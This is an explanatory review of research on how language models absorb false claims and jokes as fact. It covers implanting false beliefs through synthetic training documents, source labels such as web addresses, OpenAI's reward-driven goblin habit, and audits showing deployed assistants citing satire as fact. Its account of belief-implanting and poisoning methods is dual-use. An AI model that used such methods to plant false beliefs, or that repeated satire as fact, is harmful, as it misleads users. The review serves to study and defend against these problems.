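When the team supplied a fictional web page as a search result, giving the true account in detail, the trained model's belief in the false claims fell substantially. But a page supporting the false claim swayed the untrained model about as strongly, so the drop is better evidence that the model defers to the page than that it can recover the truth.

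### Famous names and warnings

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether credible-looking sources, like the invented university behind the bixonimania papers, make a model believe a claim more firmly. They rewrote the documents to name real, well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. None of these changes noticeably affected how firmly the model believed the claim.

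Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. It mattered more whether the documents agreed with one another and how directly they stated the claim.

The team then added warnings to the documents. The simplest stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". A longer one listed the false parts.

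| Addition to the training text | Format | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| One-sentence warning | Chats | Weaker for egregious claims only |
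| Instruction to pretend the claim is true | Documents | None for egregious claims; weaker for others on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend the claim is true | Chats | None for any grade |

When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the warnings and identified the text as false. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written even without warnings, yet training on them still changed its answers.

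A plausible explanation is that the model lowers its training penalty by predicting each next word of a document, including "450", whatever warning appears at the top. It could have learned to give that number only after a warning, but little in the training data penalised it for giving 450°F elsewhere, because the 40,000 general web texts probably included few cake recipes. The admissions in the bixonimania papers might likewise do little to stop a model from learning about the disease, if it trained on enough such text.

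### Tags with a track record

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions of invented aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters.

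In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never with definitions that had the other. For example, if a definition with the first tag said xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

The second stage contained only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions to show which were right. The model still learned more from definitions with the tag that had been reliable earlier. When the team later asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched those definitions more often. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models.

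The effect depended on each tag's record, because the model treated the tags alike when both came before right and wrong definitions equally often. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model followed them more than the evidence about a particular alias. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one, for reasons that remain unexplained.

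Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage and using the plain words "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions when asked for the person's name, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country. Negation in ordinary English therefore had only a partial effect, which is closer to what happened with the warnings about Makebelievistan.

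The two experiments are compatible if a model relies on a marker of reliability only after the marker has helped it predict other text. In Slocum's documents, treating a famous institute differently from an invented one didn't help the model predict anything. Pretraining may have taught the model to associate famous names with reliability, but only inconsistently, since real universities also appear in satire, such as The Onion's rock article.

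The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of the warnings. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and was already strong at 10,000 for the subtle claims and those about earlier events. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, and the effects simply added up, 40,000 documents with warnings would work as well as 10,000 without them, which is still enough for the model to believe a plausible claim. Egregious claims needed more documents, so warnings would weaken belief in them first. The team found this pattern, and repeating the test with 2,000 documents would show whether quantity explains it.

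Krasheninnikov's model, by contrast, had just one definition for each alias, though it trained on that definition several times, so a small difference between tags could show up much more clearly. The aliases were also meaningless strings, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them. The team acknowledges that these are toy data. Experiments that attach web domains to pretraining text come closer to how a model might learn which real sources to rely on.

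### The instruction to pretend

The instruction that kept the model from adopting any of the false claims was in a system prompt, the text that sets up a chat before the user's first message. The prompt contained the full false description, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. The team then trained the model on chats in which the assistant did so. When the team removed the prompt and asked its usual questions, the model answered correctly.

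Slocum and colleagues hypothesize that training changed a part of the model that handles role-play without changing its ordinary factual answers. They base this on the model's answers and did not locate such a part.

A simpler explanation may be that the model could predict the assistant's replies from the system prompt, which already contained the false claim, so training was less likely to store the claim in the weights. The evidence against this is inconclusive. The longer warning also summarised the false claim and failed to protect the model, but it appeared on documents rather than chats. A researcher could separate the two explanations by putting the same description in the system prompt without telling the model to pretend.

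If the role-play account is correct, fiction might be safer training material than a deadpan hoax, because the model would be writing as a narrator or character. But the experiment didn't include stories, and its instruction to pretend was far more explicit than anything in a novel.

### Leakage into unrelated answers

As a side effect, early versions of the training made models bring up the subject of their documents when nobody had asked about it. One set of documents falsely claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had easily won approval. The team tested for leakage by asking questions such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, or how to write a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. In example answers, models cited Relyvrio in the career advice and included its trial results in a scene about a character's dead sister.

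The team counted any mention of the subject, true or false, so the measure doesn't show how often the model repeated the falsehood. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a related effect in a set of models that included some trained on false cake-baking tips. The models' internal activity carried traces of their training subject even when they processed unrelated text.

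Adding ordinary web text reduced the leakage, and so did putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The team excluded the tag from the training loss, so the model learned that the subject tends to follow the tag without learning to write the tag. Ordinary users never type the tag, so the subject came up less often, though still somewhat more than in the original model.

When asked a relevant question without the tag, the model still gave the false answer. A label can therefore affect when a model brings up a subject without changing what it treats as true, so labelling jokes may not be enough to contain them.

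Something similar happened in a commercial product, though what leaked was a habit rather than a claim. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During reinforcement learning, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned the creatures.

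Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. As creature words increased in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they also increased in samples without it, by almost the same proportion but from a lower starting point.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit made common by reward enters the next round of training data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so its coding product, Codex, needed an explicit instruction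 to limit mentions of goblins.

The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy system prompt, whereas the claims in Slocum's pretend chats did not spread beyond theirs. One difference is that the pretend prompt stated the false claim in full, while the Nerdy prompt didn't mention goblins, so the model had to store that habit in its weights. This difference fits the simpler explanation of the pretend result, but the two cases also differ in training method, and a habit of style may spread more easily than a factual claim.

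### False documents and later decisions

Slocum's models mostly acted on what they had learned. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much weaker connection between a model's answer and its later decisions. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital, and trained matching models on the true capitals.

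They then used the models' answers in a guessing game, in which a simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities. The program relied on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities. It followed a fixed rule, so any change in its picks had to come from the answers. The table shows the results for four of the eight models.

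| Model | Preferred the false capital when tested directly | False capital picked in the game, after true training | False capital picked in the game, after false training | Correct picks, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
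| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |

Part of the gap comes from the game, because the program's rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the gap appears even before the program applies that rule. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

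The training text probably explains most of the difference from Slocum's results. The direct test asked models to complete sentences much like the ones they had trained on. A model trained on a thousand near-identical statements can learn the completion without connecting it to much else, as happened with paraphrases in Slocum's experiment. Varied documents about a 450°F oven taught the model both the claim and what follows from it.

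Training on false facts also did damage that the direct test didn't detect. Gemma's correct picks fell by 26 points, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10, so most of the new errors were other cities. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can end up at a third city. In some runs with half as many statements, a model still preferred the true capital when tested directly but had begun to pick the false one in the game. Further training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions.

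Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with real misinformation. Facebook posts during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences of all kinds and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The team trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts (1.76% of the total), then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

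The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 assertions. Some answers asserted arrests without the figure of 183. Posts rewritten with the misleading wording but the correct count of 24 still taught the model to assert arrests.

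The sample is small, and the three training runs varied widely, with 2, 5 and 8 assertions out of 12. The posts were also presented as sincere, so repeating them isn't a joke-as-fact error. But the result suggests that checks for a joke's telltale number could miss some errors, because a model might recommend glue without specifying an eighth of a cup.

### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

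Half the texts in Slocum's training mix supported one false claim, a proportion not found in any pretraining collection. Models that have trained on huge amounts of fiction recognise much of it as fiction. For example, if asked whether Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is a real place, a current assistant will say that it is fictional.

Slocum and Alex Cloud had raised a version of this objection two months before the paper, in their post *Narrow finetuning is different*. They warned that training on a narrow subject can make that subject unusually prominent in a model's later answers, and can leave most other behaviour unchecked because the training data doesn't cover it. Both problems would make leakage look worse than it would be after pretraining.

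But Cloud and Slocum also suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile than what it learns in ordinary training. If so, a claim the model learned in pretraining with similar support might be harder to remove. They add that the later training of commercial models, the stage that produced the goblins, is probably also much narrower than pretraining.

Models probably learn to recognise famous fiction from text outside the fiction. Episode guides, reviews and encyclopedia articles treat Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, so a model has to learn that it is fictional to predict those texts well. Slocum's false claims had no such commentary. Each warning came before a document that asserted the claim, and no separate article discussed the strange belief that cakes bake at 450°F.

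*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for the idea that models handle known fiction differently. The researchers put 100 statements before a question and measured how often 21 models stopped accepting true statements they had previously accepted. For city locations, statements about familiar fictional places caused a median loss of 27%, while statements about newly invented places caused losses of 51% to 53%. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it can't show how the models learned the fiction.

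An obscure hoax, such as bixonimania before journalists exposed it, resembles Slocum's claims more than it resembles *SpongeBob*, because hardly anyone has written about it as a hoax. But even 2,000 of Slocum's documents come to about a million tokens, far more than the two bixonimania papers. A claim that nothing contradicts may need less repetition, and pretraining may store rare facts more or less efficiently than fine-tuning does. Still, the difference in volume makes it doubtful that a single forum comment about glue, or a pair of joke papers, could implant a belief as firm as the one about cakes.

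## Experiments that label training text with its source

The warnings in Slocum's documents did little to stop a model from learning false claims, probably because nothing in the training data made the warnings useful. A web address may be more useful, since a model sees many documents from the same site and can learn what they have in common. Since 2024, several teams have attached addresses and other labels to pretraining text. Most wanted to train models on less data, so their results bear only indirectly on jokes presented as advice.

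### A marker on useful text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

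The researchers then added junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. It described people from a pool of 100 million, who each came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. The other eighth described the people the models were supposed to learn about. The table shows how much useful information the models stored, as a share of what models stored with 100 repetitions and no junk.

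| Repetitions of each useful fact | Stored with junk | Stored with junk and a marker on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 77% | Not reported |

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. It had no preset meaning, so the models had to learn from the training text that facts after it would come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li compared it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and predicted that models trained with such labels would learn by themselves which sites were rich in knowledge.

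Junk text did no harm when it described the same 1,000 people over and over in different words. By the same reasoning, a meme repeated all over the web would barely interfere with learning other facts, though the model would learn the meme itself very well.

The experiment measured crowding out, which is a different problem from context mixing. The junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones and didn't contradict them. Even a model that stored every cooking fact it had read could still repeat the joke about glue as advice.

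### MeCo: web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web pages. Their example is two texts about Tim Cook of Apple, a meme with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography that introduces him as the company's chief executive. Putting a web address in front of each text would help the model tell them apart.

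Their method, MeCo, has three parts:

1. For the first 90% of training, software puts the web domain before each document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model can use the domain to predict the document, but it gets no penalty for failing to predict the domain itself. In early trials, including that penalty slightly hurt the results.
3. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without domains, so that it also works when nobody supplies one.

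The main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more, to reach 56.7. Adding addresses raised the scores of models of three other sizes by between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The team trained each model only once because training was expensive. When they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary training with different text, the average score varied by only about 0.1, so the one-point gain is probably real. The MeCo model was very slightly worse at predicting unseen text, so the gain didn't come from better prediction.

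#### Addresses in front of questions

The team also put web addresses in front of test questions. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address, 53.6% with 4chan's address, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site.

Most of the gap between the two addresses came from the trivia address, which raised the score. The 4chan address lowered it by only about a point. Trivia sites are full of questions followed by correct answers, so the trivia address may have helped mainly by indicating the question-and-answer format, rather than because the model had learned to be more truthful on a trivia site than on 4chan. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also raised the model's average on the ten tests, from 56.7 to 57.2, although the model had never seen text from those sites.

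#### Removing and scrambling the labels

The last, unlabelled part of the training was essential. A model trained with addresses all the way through averaged only 50.3 on tests without them, 5.4 points below the ordinary model. Mixing labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training worked nearly as well as MeCo and averaged 56.4.

To test whether site names mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string. The average was still 56.7. The labels therefore didn't need to contain meaningful words, as long as they showed which documents came from the same site. Cutting addresses down to their endings, such as "org", made the groups much coarser and lowered the average to 56.2.

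The team offers two possible explanations for the benefit. The model may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or it may just organise its knowledge better, without learning which groups are good. Only the first could lead it to discount a joke site, and the experiments don't show which is right.

### What a web address leaves out

Even a model that used addresses perfectly would have trouble with the best-known errors. The Reddit comment about glue and the sensible reply about too much sauce would both carry the label "reddit.com", and ResFrac's copy of the Onion article would carry ResFrac's own domain. Ahdritz and Kleiman recognise this difficulty in their test of media literacy, placing forums and blogs in a middle category of sources that may be trustworthy but are likely to host jokes.

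Many sites are also too small for a model to learn much about them. In MeCo's main collection of web text, about 35% of the documents came from sites with roughly 100 documents or fewer. The average score fell slightly when the team replaced the addresses of these sites with "unknown", so the addresses still helped a little. But a model has little chance to learn that a blog's address means satire if the blog has only a dozen posts.

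### Short prompts and other labels

Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). Each grammar was defined by five choices between two sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. Labels on half the training sequences revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence to complete. The table shows how often the completed sequence was grammatical.

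| Length of the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81% | 0% |
| 10 symbols | 83% | 74% |
| 25 symbols | 82% | 83% |

A model that has the label during training has less need to learn to infer the source from the text. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by examining the models' internal activity. After a short prompt, this activity carried much less information about the grammar in models trained with detailed labels. This could be a serious drawback for a search assistant, because a question such as "how many rocks should i eat" gives few clues about the kind of text that should follow. The effect is likely to be milder in practice, though, because real words carry more information than symbols in a toy grammar.

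Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar pattern with real text. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and compared three kinds of label: the full web address, a rounded score for educational quality, and a broad topic and format, such as health and knowledge article. Only the address made training faster. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. It had matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without worked examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

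Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo but failed to reproduce its benefit. When given worked examples, their MeCo model scored the same as the ordinary one, and without them it scored half a point lower. They suggest that different training text, models or testing software could explain this. The one-point gain evidently depends on the setup.

#### Labels that cause mixing

The same study contains an example of a label creating the kind of error it might be expected to prevent. The team strengthened the influence of a label by adjusting the score the model gave each possible next word:

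adjusted score = score without label + strength × (score with label − score without label)

A strength of 1 gives the label's ordinary effect, and higher values exaggerate it. In one test, the prompt was "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", with the label of a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At strength 0, the model gave Caesar's attempt to become king as the reason. At strength 1, it gave the assassins' fear of his power, then moved on to Roman clothing. At strength 2, the reason it gave was "his taste in makeup", and at strength 4 it was that he wore too much jewellery.

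A serious label could also produce a false answer. With the address of a medical news site as the label, and the label's influence strengthened, the model completed "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays, though insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

#### Finer labels and labels at the end

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) revised the conclusion that only web addresses speed up training. Using the same setup, they replaced the rounded quality score with one ten times as precise, and the broad topics with open-ended descriptions written by a language model. Both finer labels raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%, while the coarse versions had made no difference. Combining the web address with the finer quality score brought no lasting extra benefit.

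Part of the gain may not come from knowing the source. The team prefixed the text with five tokens that carried no information about the document and let the model learn its own use for them. This raised the average to 47.1%.

They also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. With detailed topic labels, this again gave 47.3%. This arrangement could be the most promising one for humour, because predicting "satire" at the end of an article would give the model direct practice in recognising it. But the labels covered only addresses, quality, topic and format, and the team checked the models' internal activity for information about topic, quality and authorship, not sincerity.

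### Competing answers to the same question

Most questions in standard tests have one right answer, so they can't show whether a model picks the answer that fits the context. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with geography. For example, a model may answer that the school year starts in September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia. It has probably read both countries' answers and has to choose between them, much as it might have read both a recipe and a joke about pizza.

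The team trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. The main test had 1,700 questions, each with different correct answers for two countries. The questions didn't name a country, so the prompt supplied it separately. A model passed a question if it ranked the correct answer above the other one for both countries.

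| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, but tripling the model's size helped far more. Even the best model failed about three-quarters of the time. Both columns show results with the country in the prompt. Without the country, the two prompts would be identical, so no model could pass.

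Most of the models' improvement in predicting unseen news came from the web address alone. Adding the country or continent changed little, probably because many addresses already reveal the country.

These results are the closest any of the labelling experiments come to context mixing, but both answers in each pair were true somewhere, unlike the claim in a joke about glue. An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) is closer to the joke in that respect. Its training text contained conflicting descriptions of chatbots from named news sources, along with unattributed examples that agreed with one source more often than the other. The model learned to give the more reliable source's answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a similar preference with their random tags, but their model also partly learned definitions with the unreliable tag, even while training on answers that contradicted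 them. A "joke" label might therefore weaken what a model learns from a joke without blocking it entirely.

### "Reddit mode" and a separate channel for labels

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the mixture formula to a model trained only on Wikipedia and Reddit. Whoever writes the preceding text controls which source the model infers, so a few sentences that sound like Reddit could put it into what the paper calls "Reddit mode". The example illustrates the theory, and the team didn't measure how often this happens.

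One remedy is to give the model labels through a separate input that the text can't change. Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained this way on educational web pages cut into short passages. The labels for each passage came from a list of 844 groups of features, which the team had extracted from another language model's internal activity. Unlike a web address, these labels can change within a document, so they could in principle mark a joke in the middle of a sincere article.

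The team chose a concept for the model to express, then had another program write additions to the prompt meant to make it stop. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept only 26%. A fairer comparison may be Pythia, an older model that the team had fine-tuned to follow such instructions. Pythia kept 85%, but it did much worse than Mancelle-3B against a stronger kind of attack.

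The separate channel prevents "Reddit mode" only if someone sets the labels. Otherwise, Mancelle-3B predicts them from the text so far, and the wording of a question can again influence them. A developer could set labels that suit serious advice, but would have to change them when a user asked for a joke or a story.

### No test of jokes presented as fact

None of these labelling experiments measured whether models repeat jokes as fact. The closest test is TruthfulQA, one of the ten used in the MeCo paper, but most of its questions are about sincere misconceptions. The results were inconsistent.

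| Model size and web collection | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion weights, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion weights, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion weights, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 1.6 billion weights, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion weights, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |

The largest gain was on C4, the collection that produced the weakest models overall. Labels may help more when the training text is lower quality, but a single run is only weak evidence for that.

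A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't necessarily indicate a better model, either. The model trained with addresses throughout had the worst average on the ten tests but the highest TruthfulQA score in the table, 41.0%. Adding an invented fact-checking address to the prompt raised the main MeCo model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so training with addresses hadn't made the model more responsive to that address.

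Mukherjee and colleagues suggest extending their design from countries to types of source. For jokes, a researcher could pair the same cooking question with a recipe site and a joke forum, and count how often each model gave the joke answer only for the forum. A third condition, with no source, would matter most because users don't normally supply one. The researcher would also need to fine-tune the models into assistants before testing them. Fine-tuning might strengthen or erase the effect of training with addresses, but Gao and colleagues didn't examine this.

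### Labelling, filtering and separate training

A developer who wanted to keep jokes out of advice could label sources, remove the jokes from the training text, or train different models on different sources.

| Approach | Main costs | Likely effect on humour |
|---|---|---|
| Label sources | Nothing for web addresses; a great deal of computing for detailed labels | The model still learns humour and might learn better where it belongs |
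| Filter out jokes | Classifying the whole collection; losing serious text by mistake | The model gets worse at writing humour and probably at recognising it |
| Train separately | Training and running several models; choosing one for each question | One model learns humour and the others don't |

#### Labelling

Web crawls already record addresses, so using them as labels takes no extra labeling work. More detailed labels can take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU hours having a language model write a topic for each document, roughly as much as they spent training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Castillo and colleagues estimate that producing their labels would add about half the computation of pretraining if each document appeared only once.

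Labelling would add a smaller percentage to the cost of training a large commercial model, because the cost of labelling depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also rises with the size of the model. Labels that doubled the cost for the small model would add about 1% for a model with 100 times as many weights trained on the same text.

Labelling is also the only one of the three approaches that could directly help with retrieval. A search system has the address of every page it fetches and could pass that address to a model that had learned to use addresses in pretraining. None of the experiments tested labelling with retrieved pages.

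#### Filtering

A quality filter can leave in text that isn't sincere. The main collection in the MeCo experiments had already been filtered for quality, yet its five most common sites included FanFiction.net and Urban Dictionary, where users define slang, often jokingly. Applying the filter more strictly gave an average score of 56.0, a smaller gain than adding web addresses gave, and the team doesn't report checking whether the stricter filter removed humour.

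Blocking known satirical sites would be easy but would miss copies such as ResFrac's. A classifier run on every page could catch some of those copies, but it would also remove serious text. Forums would be a particular problem, because deleting Reddit to remove the glue comment would also delete much sincere advice.

The greater risk is that the model would no longer be able to interpret the kind of text the filter had removed. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of the training text, models became worse at predicting news from that continent, and labels didn't make up for the missing text. Roland and So's Wikipedia-only model was similarly weak at predicting novels. A model trained without satire would presumably have the same trouble with an Onion article, so filtering could reduce errors learned in training while increasing errors in interpreting retrieved pages.

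#### Separate training

The news experiment also included four models, each trained on news from one continent, which predicted their own continent's news better than news from elsewhere. A single model trained on labeled news from all four continents came close to the separate models on each continent's news and did better on the combined set. Each separate model trained on as much text as the single model, so producing all four took about four times as much training.

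A system could send factual questions to a model trained only on serious text and requests for humour to another model. Most requests would be easy to sort, but explaining a joke about geologists requires knowledge of both jokes and geology. The serious model would also have the same trouble with a satirical page as a model whose developers had filtered satire out of its training text. Using separate models doesn't avoid the work of labelling, because the developer would still have to sort the training text by source.

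#### A possible combination

Labelling could be combined with a small amount of filtering in MeCo's last stage, when the model trains on ordinary text without addresses. That text presumably includes some jokes, so the model learns that unlabelled text may be joking. A developer could instead keep labelled jokes in the first 90% of training and remove jokes from the last 10%. The model would still learn a great deal of humour, but should be more likely to treat an unlabelled question as sincere. The developer would have to classify only a tenth of the text. None of these teams has tried this, and during the final stage the model might forget some of what it had learned about jokes.

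## How often deployed assistants make such errors

Nobody has published a rate of joke-as-fact errors for any deployed assistant. Laboratory tests such as Phare and the SMeL Test measured how models handle satire or fiction that researchers selected, so the results don't show how often ordinary users encounter these errors. Several studies of real products come closer, but each measures something broader or narrower than jokes presented as fact.

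In May 2024, Google said that harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content appeared in response to fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. This is the best-known figure but the least relevant, because it leaves out errors that break no content policy, such as the false record for roundabouts in Cwmbran. The glue advice might have counted as harmful, but Google didn't say whether it did.

Counting unique queries also gives the same weight to an error that a million people saw as to one that a single person saw. Google mentioned the figure in connection with monitoring feedback and outside reports. If it found the violations that way, the figure omits any that nobody reported.

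### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The largest relevant study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added their own questions. In all, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

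Significant issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader, appeared in 45% of answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, and accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, in 20%. The rate of accuracy problems ranged only from 18% to 22% across assistants, while the rate of sourcing problems varied widely.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Opinion presented as fact | Missing context |
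|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 6% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%. Gemini often credited a broadcaster but linked to a different site or gave no link. The prompt may have caused this, because it began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

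Across all the answers, 6% had a significant problem separating opinion from fact, with a range from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. The typical example is a politician's claim repeated without attribution, although this score sounds closest to joke-as-fact errors. Copilot, for instance, stated as fact that NATO membership gives "the best security guarantees in modern history", which came from an interview with a Czech politician. The rate of errors involving satire could also be higher than 6%, since a journalist could have recorded a satirical source under sourcing or accuracy instead.

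#### Satire in the answers

In the study, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical segment on the broadcaster's own radio service. Gemini quoted the segment's lewd pun about Musk's right arm as evidence and misquoted another line by adding words. Its link led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of this. The segment was a few months old and the quotations were close to Radio France's transcript, so Gemini had probably fetched the text and then linked to the wrong page.

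The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of errors, describes two more cases, both from Perplexity. On the same question about Musk, it linked to De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, without mentioning the satire. Asked by Radio France why people hate Tesla, it relied on a satirical column to claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility and even shame. This error is harder to spot than advice to eat rocks, because the rest of the answer was factual and the claim may even be true.

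The toolkit files such cases under "inappropriate category of source" but gives no count. All three answers came from the shared questions, so at least three of the 2,709 answers, or about one in 900, used satire as a factual source. There may have been others, because the EBU published these three as examples.

One in 900 is also not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. The prompts steered assistants towards particular broadcasters, and Radio France publishes comedy as well as news, which could explain two of the three cases. But the questions were about major news stories with plenty of serious coverage, so a data void explains none of the three cases. The graders also had an interest in the result, because they worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information.

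The products have changed since this test. Between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and this one, the share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones.

### Chatbot audits in 2026

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote the questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages over two weeks in February. The models averaged 88% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 96%. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

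They also sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types. In 71.5% of cases, the system had found nothing useful or had found a different source with different details. It had the right source but misread it in only 3.3%. None of the eight types covers humour. If a satirical page had displaced a news report, the error would probably have counted as a retrieval problem, so the study can't show whether this happened.

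A smaller test in the study, which used questions with false premises, is the part most relevant to jokes. The researchers took real news stories, changed one detail and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked for a figure from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, when the BBC had attributed that figure to another group. Models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same period. The table shows how four of them scored on 100 altered questions each.

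| Model | Correct answers | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |
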